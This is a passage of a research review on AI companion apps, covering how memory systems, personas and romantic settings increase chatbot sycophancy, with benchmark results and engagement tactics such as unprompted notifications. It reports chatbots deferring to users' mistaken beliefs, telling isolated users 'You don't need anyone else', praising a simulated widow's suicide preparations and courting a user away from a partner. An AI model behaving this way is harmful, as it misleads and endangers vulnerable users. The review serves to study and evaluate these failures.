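Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests (MIST) to measure the effect of this difference. It uses 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. The dilemmas came from a collection that leaves out controversial norms, so most people would agree on the answers. For each question, a language model invented a mistaken belief that would lead someone to the wrong option. Two models then acted out a conversation of up to four turns each, in which the "user" insisted on the mistake and the "assistant" kindly corrected it.

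The model under test then answered the original question in five conditions: with no context, with the full transcript, and with notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the transcript. The main measure was

S = P(y = w | y₀ = c)

where y₀ is the model's answer without context, c is the correct answer, y is its answer in the condition being tested, and w is the wrong option that the user's belief supports. S therefore covers only questions that the model can get right by itself, and gives the share on which it switches to the user's answer.

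Without context, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the right action in 94.8% of the 200 moral dilemmas. When given the full transcript, it switched to the user's answer on 5.7% of the dilemmas it had answered correctly. It switched on 41.2% with notes from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. With Mem0, its overall accuracy fell to 55.7%, when guessing would have scored 50%. Mem0 had added an average of only 1.3 notes per dilemma, totalling about 35 words.

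In one dilemma, the user argued that a parent could put off changing a nappy if the baby seemed comfortable, but conceded in passing that changing it promptly protects the skin. Mem0 recorded that the user was a busy mother who thought a delay was fine, but recorded nothing about skin. The model switched to the user's answer.

The effect was far smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the transcript to between 2.6% and 3.7% with notes. A plausible reason is that a user's opinion doesn't change the answer to a chemistry problem, but a model can treat a user's values as relevant to what someone ought to do. Questions about sisters and boyfriends are more like the moral dilemmas than the chemistry problems.

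The researchers also ran the test on four other models. These are the rates on the moral dilemmas. They come from a separate set of runs, so GPT-5.2's figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
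| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Every model did worse with every memory system, except MiniMax with MemOS on the science questions, where the difference was within the noise.

### Why the correction disappears

To find out which corrections survive extraction, Bensal and colleagues varied the earlier conversation and tested GPT-5.2 again. In one version the assistant agreed with the user's mistake, and in another it firmly challenged it. With the full transcript, the challenge cut sycophancy on the moral dilemmas from 15.5% to 5.3%. With Mem0 it made almost no difference (43.7% against 42.1%). Sycophancy fell from 43.7% to 31.0% with MemOS and from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. Zep's rates are probably lower partly because it sometimes stores what the assistant said as well as what the user said.

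But when the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9% with Mem0 and 5.8% with MemOS. The systems can evidently store a correction, but do so much more reliably when the user repeats it. Users' accurate beliefs carry over into the model's answers just as easily. When the user had been right, notes from Mem0 and MemOS led GPT-5.2 to the correct answer on about 87% of the moral dilemmas it had first got wrong, though there were only around ten of those.

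Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main cause, but their comparison of contents and wording suggests that the prompt matters almost as much, at least for moral questions. The sycophancy rate was 20.0% when they put extracted notes into the prompt they normally used for transcripts, and 21.4% when they put the transcript into the prompt they used for memories. Notes in the memory prompt gave 31.2%, while GPT-5.2's rate with an ordinary transcript was about 6%. A heading that presents text as memories may make the model treat the text as relevant to its answer. Operators write that heading and can change it without changing the memory store.

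Sycophancy appears to depend more on what the system keeps from a conversation than on how much it keeps. When the team replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas averaged 57% of its level with notes, and it didn't rise steadily as the summaries got shorter.

### Repairs and their costs

The researchers tried three repairs on Mem0, all with GPT-5.2. They also checked each one on LoCoMo-MC10, which tests whether a system can recall facts from long conversations, because a repair could stop memory from causing sycophancy simply by making the system forget everything.

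| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's turns too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary in place of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The second repair worked by relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, because Mem0 concentrates on what users say. The resulting notes attribute both sides of the argument to the user. According to one note, the user thought John should break up with Lisa by text but also believed that breakups should happen in person. The researchers present this as an experiment, not as something a company should deploy, because a companion that confuses its own remarks with the user's beliefs would create new problems.

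The summaries, which recorded who had said what, reduced sycophancy the most. The rate was still twice what GPT-5.2 showed with the transcript, and the researchers had no method for updating a summary when later conversations contradicted it, which an app that people use daily for a year would need. Still, the repairs removed up to two-thirds of the sycophancy without changing the chat model, which is good evidence that much of the problem can be fixed outside it.

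Filtering out harmful notes before they reach the model looks less promising. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the question, the notes or both, when a model would abandon a correct answer. The classifiers mostly performed poorly, and notes that flip an answer often look much like notes that don't.

### A test built from failures

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief might distort the answer to a neutral question. Each case included 4 to 16 memories. The median failure rate was 97.8%. Three models, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen3, failed every case.

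Comparing these numbers with the results of other tests requires two corrections. The first is for scoring, because each model answered three times and failed if any answer was sycophantic. On a single attempt, the median failure rate was about 87%, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Grok-4.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail. A language model wrote a set of memories and a question, three target models answered, and a judge scored how sycophantic the answers were. The search program then produced variations on the highest-scoring cases. It generated 660 candidates, and 441 remained after testing on held-out models and removing near-duplicates. Human reviewers then discarded those that seemed unnatural. The paper claims that the sycophancy cases "approximate deployment risk", which is hard to accept because human reviewers can confirm that a case could happen,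 but not that it happens often. A rate of 97.8% on cases chosen for causing failure shows that the weakness exists in nearly all the models, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet it.

As a control, the benchmark's researchers gave five of the models all 200 questions without any memories, and the mean failure rate was about 30%. The judge still had the memories, so it may have marked some answers as sycophantic because they happened to match a belief in them. The true failure rate without memories could therefore be lower than 30%, which would make the effect of memory larger.

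In another control, on 50 cases, the team gave each question the memories from a different case. Failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most failures therefore depend on a particular belief relevant to the question, though the mere presence of memories explains some of them.

Selective retrieval is a limited solution because a good retrieval system will find the stored belief that bears on the question. Requiring memories to be much closer in meaning to the question reduced average sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But in a separate set of cases, where the model needed its memories to answer well, the same requirement raised failures from 20% to 97%. Using another language model to pick the memories left sycophancy almost unchanged.

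Good recall didn't prevent sycophancy either. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the cases in which memory was useful, but 87.5% of the sycophancy cases. An operator who tests a companion's recall will learn almost nothing about whether it can disagree with users.

### When the full transcript is no better

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that whole transcripts can cause the same trouble, so MIST alone is not enough reason for apps to give them to models. The study compared seven memory systems with giving the model the full dialogue and, for factual questions, with giving it no memory. The stored memories were often innocent preferences or associations. For example, a user might have fond memories of Sydney and later ask for the capital of Australia.

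On factual questions, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer that the memory pointed to more often when they had either the full dialogue or a memory system. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 27.4% without memory to 44.7% with the full dialogue, and to between 44.5% and 64.7% with the seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 18.7% to 32.7% with the dialogue, and to between 32.0% and 42.7% with the systems. The dialogue alone raised the rate from 23.8% to 34.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 29.9% to 50.2% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was 37.0% with the dialogue and 47.3% with Mem0.

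The most likely reason for the difference from MIST is that in MIST's main version, the assistant had told the user that they were wrong, and the model could read that correction in the transcript. A remark about liking Sydney gives an assistant nothing to correct. A transcript can only protect the user if somebody in it disagreed with them, which may be rare in a conversation with a devoted boyfriend character.

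Xiang and colleagues also tested questions on which the user's preference conflicted with evidence from earlier in the conversation. Qwen3-8B followed the preference rather than the evidence in 99.3% of cases when given the full dialogue and in 69.0% when using Mem0. DeepSeek did so in 40.3% of cases with the full dialogue, 17.4% with a memory system called A-Mem, and 98.0% with another called SuperMemory.

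Outdated memories are another important problem for companions. If our user makes up with their sister in May, a system that still retrieves the complaint from March will give the model outdated information about the quarrel. In the benchmark's cases of this type, DeepSeek followed the outdated preference 16.3% of the time when given the full dialogue, 41.4% with Mem0 and 48.6% with a system called LightMem. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-8B, LightMem had retrieved only the old preference in 70.6% of cases.

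Simple instructions had mixed effects. Reminding DeepSeek to use memories only where appropriate raised its accuracy on questions where memories conflicted with evidence by 31.6 points in the full-dialogue condition. But the reminder lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on requests for personal advice, where it was right to use the memory. Asking the model "Are you sure?" usually made its answers worse.

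### Real conversations

Unlike the studies described so far, which relied on invented conversations, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models to judge ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's readers had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that this person was at fault.

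Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
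| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile did much more damage than the conversations it came from, which agrees with MIST. But the mechanism cannot be quite the same, because the conflicts were standard stories the researchers had chosen. The profiles would not normally have contained the student's opinion about them, let alone an opinion without its correction. Jain and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be responsible, because it told the model to personalise its answer when using the profile. If so, the models may have treated this as an instruction to be agreeable.

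Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations about facts and writing, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by an average of 1.5 points across 14 models. The two studies used different models, questions and filler, so the effect of length alone remains unclear.

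When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a message written for that user, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. The operator also chooses where the profile goes in the prompt.

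### The memory system or the model

Bensal and colleagues call memory-induced sycophancy "a systemic property of the memory layer" rather than a weakness of particular models. Their strongest evidence is that every model they tested got worse on the moral dilemmas, and that changes to Mem0 alone removed most of the effect in GPT-5.2. A family or regulator who accepted this reading would hold the app operator responsible, because it chose the memory system and decided how to present its notes.

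The results by model support the other reading. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change when it received real students' profiles. Among Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 14 models, the same invented profiles raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. If one model can receive a profile with almost no increase in inappropriate agreement, the profile alone does not explain the large increases in others. Xiang and colleagues' analysis of errors also supports this reading. With Qwen3-8B and three of the memory systems, 61–62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant information. When Mem0 supplied both the evidence and the conflicting preference, Qwen3-8B was right only 36.4% of the time, compared with 70.0% when Mem0 supplied the evidence alone. However, Mem0 supplied the evidence alone in just 3% of cases.

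MIST's formula strengthens the evidence that the model is at fault, because it counts only questions that the model had already answered correctly with no help. The model therefore did not need the assistant's correction, which the memory system dropped, to find the right answer. It gave a different answer after receiving a sentence about what the user believed. "The user believes that a delay is fine" accurately reports the user's belief, and a model that treated it only as a report would have no reason to change its answer.

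A bad note is still a fault in the memory system, even if a better model could resist it. The differences in MIST suggest that the memory system and the model matter to a similar degree. Switching from Mem0 to Zep lowered sycophancy on the moral dilemmas by 24 to 38 points, depending on the model. Switching from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 16 to 39 points, depending on the memory system. The most reasonable reading is that the memory system determines which of the user's beliefs reach the model and whether any objection comes with them, while training determines how far the model defers to those beliefs. How to divide a joint effect between the two is a separate problem, but an operator that rents its model can work on its memory system at once.

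None of the five studies tested the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. Developers have reduced other forms of sycophancy between versions, and if newer models learn to treat notes as reports, the choice of memory system will matter less. Companion apps built on older or cheaper open models would be the last to benefit.

### From test questions to months of companionship

All of this evidence comes from factual questions, moral dilemmas and requests for advice or recommendations. None of the studies tested a companion app's own memory system. Jain and colleagues couldn't even test the memory features of the main assistants, because companies do not offer them through their APIs. The longest real histories covered about two weeks of mostly practical questions, and MIST's conversations lasted four turns.

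A companion's memory holds different material, much of it about feelings, other people and the relationship with the character. On these subjects there may be no correct answer for the model to abandon. The measures used here would miss a companion that brought up an old grievance every time the user mentioned their sister, as long as it never endorsed a false claim. They would also miss any benefit, such as the comfort of not having to explain a bereavement twice.

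The effect could grow stronger over time. If a note about the sister leads Leo to side with the user, the user may repeat the complaint with more conviction, and the system may save a firmer version of it to memory. Such a loop would help explain how isolation or a shared delusion develops over many chats, but these studies could not observe one because each tested a single answer to a fixed set of memories. In MIST, sycophancy fell most sharply when the user took back the mistaken belief and the system recorded the change, which suggests that taking back a belief might interrupt the loop. Users are more likely to do this if someone disagrees with them, and a person who has withdrawn from family and friends may have only the companion to disagree with them.

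## Personas and romantic roleplay settings

The character a companion plays matters a great deal when no one else is left to disagree with the user. A general assistant might question the user's remark about the sister, but the same model playing Leo may endorse it because Leo is described as devoted.

### What goes into a persona

Most personas combine a description of the character, some sample dialogue and rules for staying in role. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) documents the form that Character.AI users fill in to create a character. It requires only a name and a greeting, which opens the conversation. The creator can add a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters (roughly 5,000 words) that tells the model how the character behaves.

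To find out which fields reach the model, the researchers made 40 copies of one character and stated its age in a single field of each. When asked, 39 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer. The researchers then made 50 copies with different ages in different fields. No field consistently overrode the others, and the more the fields conflicted, the more often the character gave an age that appeared in none of them. A creator who writes in one field that Leo respects the user's family, and in another that he sneers at them, can't be sure how he will behave.

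A one-line persona that names a famous character can produce detailed behaviour that comes from the model layer, because the model's initial training data may have included a lot of text about that character. Among the most popular characters on Character.AI, 39% came from existing games, shows or books, as did the *Game of Thrones* character that Sewell Setzer III talked to.

Some companies also train the model itself for roleplay. Chai trained its model on novels, and Meta gave its reward models each character's instructions. After such training, the model would still be good at playing characters like Leo even if his persona card were deleted.

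### Staying in role during a crisis

Suppose the character card for a companion named Leo says that he never leaves the story or admits to being an AI, while the operator's system prompt says to offer a helpline if the user mentions suicide. The model receives both instructions as text, and its training determines how strongly it follows each. The rule about staying in role applies to every message, but the helpline rule applies only if the model treats the danger as real, and a roleplay gives it reasons to treat it as fiction. A reply can also seem to satisfy both rules when it doesn't. For example, Leo can express fear for the user in character and never mention a helpline.

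*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes two conversations between simulated users and a "Friend" character on Character.AI. When a simulated widow described preparing for suicide, the character praised her preparations and offered no crisis resource in 20 turns. With a simulated middle-aged man, the chatbot answered partly in story prose ("Marcus felt his stomach drop"). The conversation continued after a content filter intervened, again with no crisis resource. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. They also don't show that the persona caused the failures, since the same model might have failed without one.

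The usual way of measuring roleplay quality can make the conflict worse. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) scored characters partly on consistency, and a reply lost marks if it referred to being a language model. That is reasonable in a study of roleplay, but an operator that trained its model to maximise such a score would penalise it for stepping out of character, even when a user needs it to.

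Breaking off the roleplay at every dark remark would not work either. One Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues used chatbots to rehearse situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, and considered this an important part of recovery. Many other users complained that filters cut off their stories halfway through a reply.

An operator can avoid some of this conflict by putting the helpline in the interface, where it appears regardless of what Leo says. It can also have a separate system advise the character. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive on Character.AI. Every three turns, the system assessed the conversation and suggested how the character should respond. The share of simulated patients whose depression scores rose by a clinically meaningful amount fell from 9.4% to zero, and in the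 paper's example, Volkov kept his manner but was no longer cruel. The patients were language models, so this is stronger evidence about what the character said than about how it would affect a person.

### A jealous character or an agreeable model

When a companion app says of a user's sister, "Of course she's jealous, what we have is rare," the model could be agreeing with whatever the user hints at, or it could equally be playing a possessive boyfriend, who would resent the sister whatever the user thought of her.

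One way to distinguish sycophancy from a possessive persona is to reverse the user's opinion. If the user writes "My sister's right, I do talk to you too much", a sycophantic model should agree, while a possessive character like Leo should object. The test works less well for a devoted character, because a boyfriend whose character card says he supports the user in everything may agree with either opinion. In that case the card itself instructs the model to be sycophantic, so the tester would have to delete it and see how much agreement remains.

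The distinction affects the remedy. Training a model to disagree more might not help with a possessive character, who already disagrees with anyone who threatens the relationship.

### Replika's romantic partners

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman per condition. The ninth was an incel, a member of a misogynistic online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist chose the best description of each user, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the roles. A second module checked each message for consistency before the app received it.

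Each simulated user had a paid Replika Pro account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. They started with about 40 exchanges of getting-to-know-you conversation, then went through nine risky scenarios. Four scenarios were specific to the user's condition, and five, including infidelity and risky sexual roleplay, were the same for everyone. This produced 1,674 pairs of messages. GPT-5 sorted Replika's replies into four types and separately marked a reply as harmful if it normalised risky behaviour, reinforced a harmful belief or undermined the user's safety.

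Nearly all the harm comes from one type of reply, called "supportive reinforcement and mirroring", which validates the user, reflects the user's feelings or offers reassurance. The counts of harmful replies below are calculated from the paper's rates for each kind of user.

| Type of reply | Replies | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reinforcement and mirroring | 1,522 | 235 | 15.4% |
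| Neutral, factual or passive | 73 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Redirection | 56 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Rejection and boundary-keeping | 23 | 0 | 0% |

In total, 237 replies were harmful, or 14.2%, although the paper's text gives 15.2%. Supportive replies make up 99% of the harmful ones, but they also make up 91% of all replies, so the difference in rates is more informative. Of the supportive replies, 15.4% were harmful, compared with 1.3% of the other three types together. This difference comes partly from the definitions, because refusing a harmful request counts as boundary-keeping and is therefore very unlikely to be marked harmful.

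Whether Replika's reply was harmful depended heavily on what the user had just said. Its replies were harmful 65.8% of the time when the user had announced or requested something risky, 21.4% when they had disclosed a risky behaviour or state, and 13.6% when they had expressed a harmful belief. Its warm manner, mostly harmless in ordinary conversation, was mostly harmful when someone asked for support in doing something dangerous.

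Replika did best where the danger was most explicit. None of its replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, and 6.2% were harmful in the one about self-harm. In a scenario where depressed users withdrew from other people, 46.9% were harmful, with replies such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The rate reached 62.5% in two of the eating disorder scenarios. This may be because the company had built safeguards for suicide and self-harm but not for isolation, which is less alarming in any single message and more typical of relationships with companion apps.

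These rates depend on GPT-5's harm labels, which matched human labels on 86.8% of the 250 pairs the researchers checked. If those pairs resembled the full set, a classifier that labelled every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. The rates differ so much between scenarios that the broad pattern is probably right, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The supportive replies also probably weren't all mirroring. One simulated user was afraid that leaving a partner for Replika would be a huge mistake. Replika warned that staying might lead to regret and asked, "What if choosing me could lead to something better?" GPT-5 classified this as supportive reinforcement and mirroring, but Replika was arguing against the user's hesitation, as a romantic rival would. The category therefore mixes agreement that may come from the model's training with courtship that may come from the girlfriend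 or boyfriend setting.

Repeating the test with the same accounts in friend mode would have helped to separate the two, but every account was romantic. The researchers also ran the test on Character.AI with two fairly neutral characters, called Boyfriend and Arranged Girlfriend, and deliberately avoided characters advertised as toxic. Of the 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful. The two apps differ in their models, characters and filters, so the higher rate on Character.AI can't be attributed to any one of these.

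### The user who writes the character

On Character.AI, the people who create characters are a third contributor, alongside the model developer and the app operator. Kieserman and colleagues collected the pages of about 5.8 million characters made by some 338,000 creators. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters and a random sample of 1,000, all in English. The median number of interactions was 28.8 million for the popular characters and 796 for the random sample.

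| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Jealous, obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

Obsessive characters were twice as common among popular characters as in the random sample. Users may seek them out, or the platform may show them to more people, and the study can't separate these explanations. Most characters whose creators specified a gender were male. Many put the user in a weaker position, such as a chief executive's assistant or a gangster's captive.

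Outsiders may misjudge the appeal of such characters, because reading someone else's conversation is different from choosing a character and talking to it. Anthis and colleagues showed people simulated conversations in which a chatbot displayed behaviours such as validating the user or claiming a personal bond. On average, readers found these chatbots less likable and less trustworthy than a neutral one.

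The study by Kieserman and colleagues examined character descriptions rather than conversations, so it doesn't show that a character described as violent behaves violently. The 2,078 Reddit posts they also analysed suggest that a character's description is only loosely connected to its behaviour. Some users complained that chatbots pushed family stories or friendships towards sex without being asked. More users complained that filters made romantic characters too tame.

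Users disagreed about who was responsible for what a bot said. Some blamed the platform, and others blamed the creator, for example for not knowing how to use the tools. Some creators accepted the blame and took their characters offline to rework them, while others put disclaimers in the greeting saying they didn't fully control the character. Some users blamed whoever was chatting, as in the question "what did you to make it act like that?" Another theory was that characters pick up bad habits from conversations with other people.

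Each of these views has some merit, but the contributors don't have equal control. A creator decides that Leo is possessive. The operator designs the form, decides what it will accept, makes new characters public by default and chooses the model that turns the creator's description into dialogue. The form also offers a sample greeting, in which a neighbour whose power is out comes to the door and won't leave. The creator sees none of the model's training and often has to learn what each field does by trial and error.

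The person chatting may have even less control than the creator. Creators can keep a persona's definition private, so someone who finds a jealous boyfriend through a search may not know what the definition says, while someone who wrote him for private use does. The argument that the user asked for the behavior is therefore stronger when the user wrote the persona than when the user picked a name and a picture. An investigator would need the definition as it stood on the day of the conversation, along with a record of who wrote it and how the user found the persona.

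### The same persona on different models

A tester could measure how much a persona contributes by running the same personas on several models. Few studies have done this with companion characters. The closest ones mostly use small or older models and test opinions or harmful requests more often than relationships.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, on 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. With each persona, the models answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, but these nine models were less sycophantic on average with a persona than without one.

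Llama 3.1 8B shows both results clearly. Its agreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 with no persona and averaged 0.05 with one. Across personas, the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was 0.87. Making Leo more agreeable would probably make this model flatter the user more, even if Leo still flattered less than the plain assistant. In contrast, the score for the small Gemma 3 1B rose from 0.37 without a persona to 0.59 with one. The researchers detected agreement largely by matching keywords, which could misread a reply in a character's voice, so the drop from the baseline is less certain than the differences between personas.

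Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, tested romantic partners. They told five Llama models to be the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. The user then described behaviour such as making the other person apologise for nothing, and asked whether it was controlling or abusive. It always was. In some versions the user suggested the right answer and in others the wrong one. The measure of how much a persona changed the user's influence simplifies to

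R = (P_c − P_i) / (B_c − B_i) − 1

where P_c and P_i are the model's accuracy with the persona when the user suggests the correct and the incorrect answer, and B_c and B_i are the same without it. A score of 0 means the persona made no difference, and 1 means the user's suggestion had twice the effect.

The instruction to be someone's husband made the Llama 3 models easier to sway (scores above zero) and the older Llama 2 models harder to sway (scores below zero). Male characters on Llama 3 were the most easily swayed, especially about controlling behaviour. The contrast between generations is weaker than it looks, because Llama 2 often refused to answer. Its 13-billion-parameter version left almost 90% of the abuse questions unanswered. The score is also a ratio, so it can become very large when the model without a persona was barely influenced.

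Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, prompted four models with 25 personas. Broadly the same personas led to the most unsafe answers on every model, although the overall rates differed. Adding five harmless sample exchanges to the persona cut the rate of unsafe answers from 31.6% to 2.8% on one model but only from 28.9% to 23.0% on another. The researchers tested requests for harmful content, which few companion users make, but the result suggests that a persona's sample dialogue deserves as much scrutiny as its description.

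The kind of role a model plays matters, as well as whether it plays one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a test of 275 roles on one model, Qwen 3 32B, that measured how far each role moved the model's internal activity from its default assistant character. The "angel" and "demon" roles moved it about equally far, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

A persona's influence can also fade. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models playing eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first the models followed harmful requests more often in character than without a persona. Over time they became less like their characters, and their safety moved back towards that of the model without a persona, even though the persona stayed in the system prompt. The characters answered interview questions or did practical tasks, so it's unclear whether a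 boyfriend persona would fade in a conversation about the relationship itself. If it did, the operator would have a commercial reason to prevent it, since users complain when characters become bland.

Of these tests, only the one by Qiu and colleagues used a live companion platform. They ran four Character.AI characters in two dialogue styles, called Meow and Roar. Simulated patients' depression scores worsened in 33% of conversations with a character called Alex Volkov in Meow and 100% in Roar. With another, called Possessive Demon, the rate fell from 29% in Meow to 21% in Roar. If this is right, the harm depends on the combination of character and style. But there were only 24 conversations per combination, and the paper doesn't say whether the styles run on different models. It also gives two figures for how often Volkov in Roar caused a clinically meaningful decline, 29.2% in the main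 test and 9.4% before the safeguard trial, so the estimates are unstable.

### Relationship modes, affection scores and age limits

An operator can offer romance as a setting. Replika lets users choose their relationship with the character and reserves romantic ones for paying subscribers. The choice changes the instructions the model receives, so the same message about the sister could get a friend's answer or a boyfriend's. Charging for romance gives the company a direct financial interest in the user's attachment. The company can also remove the feature, as Replika did with erotic roleplay in 2023.

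An affection score makes the relationship something like a game. xAI, which owns both the Grok models and the Grok app, introduced an animated girlfriend called Ani in July 2025, at first for paying subscribers. Talking to Ani raised a visible affection level, and higher levels unlocked more revealing clothes and more sexual conversation. A version of the character's instructions that circulated online described a jealous partner in a codependent relationship with the user. If that text is genuine, someone at the company specified the jealousy, so training data isn't needed to explain it.

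A score of this kind is part of the app layer, but it can change what the model writes if the app uses it to alter the persona. It also gives the user a reason to please the character, which reverses the usual direction of sycophancy. Two people who talk to the same character at different levels are in effect using different products. Holding the level fixed would let a tester separate the score's effect from the persona's.

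Written policies can affect both product design and model training. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had allowed its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that enforcement had been inconsistent. Deleting the passages would not undo any training that had already relied on them.

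Age limits control who can talk to a character but don't change the character. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 until it announced in late October 2025 that it would bar those under 18. Kieserman and colleagues found that 20% of its popular characters were set in schools, compared with 14% of the random sample, and took this as a sign that young users were driving their popularity. An age limit that worked could prevent a good deal of harm on a platform with so many teenagers. It would not protect a lonely adult talking to the same possessive boyfriend character, and an operator may loosen its filters if it believes all its users are adults.

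## Notifications, farewell messages and other prompts to return

Some features of a companion app work when the user is away or about to leave. Suppose our user has not opened the app for a day. A timer on the company's server runs out, and the app has the model write a short message as Leo, using the stored notes about the sister. The user's phone shows "Did your sister keep you busy all day?" The user replies, perhaps with a new complaint, and the memory system may store that too, giving the model more material for the next message.

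If the timer were switched off, the app would not send the message, whichever model it used. Notifications are therefore almost entirely a result of app design. But the model still makes the wording tactful or jealous, and an operator can also let a model decide part of the timing.

### Chatbots that write first

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month on the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. Every three minutes, a program picked one of three starting points for each user: the recent conversation, a stored memory or a "thought" of Lita's own. A model drafted a message from it, and a second model call was used to decide whether to send the draft, with an instruction to hold back when in doubt. Lita had to wait at least five minutes between messages.

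Lita also shows that a longer history does not automatically improve a companion's memory. The store meant to model each user's habits discarded 73.6% of its observations because the test for matching notes looked for spaces between words, and the notes were in Japanese, which is normally written without them. Six of the nine participants described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet. Frequent unprompted messages from a companion evidently don't guarantee attachment, at least among colleagues trying out a prototype.

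Meta tested unprompted chatbot messages on its own platforms. In 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines for "Project Omni", in which the data-labelling firm Alignerr was helping to train customisable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the project would "provide value for users" and improve re-engagement and retention. In one example, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks.

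Under these rules, a chatbot could write first only to someone who had already started a conversation with it, and if that person ignored the message, it could not send another. Messages had to fit the character, keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them. The Decoder adds that the user must have sent at least five messages within 14 days. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* instead describes the 14 days as the period after a chat starts during which the chatbot may send a follow-up.

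Rules about when to send follow-up messages belong to the app layer. But Meta was using the guidelines in training, so some of the follow-up behavior would end up in the model's weights. If another company ran the same model without Meta's timing rules, its users might get the chatty follow-ups with fewer limits on when they arrive.

Some companion apps use much more aggressive prompts. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues left five apps unused for 4 hours and then for 25 hours, and recorded what the apps sent. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for enabling notifications. Those two and Replika also rewarded the first visit of each day, a practice similar to streaks, in which an app counts consecutive days of use. Linky displayed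 its daily rewards on the subscription screen, so that anyone collecting them would see the prices.

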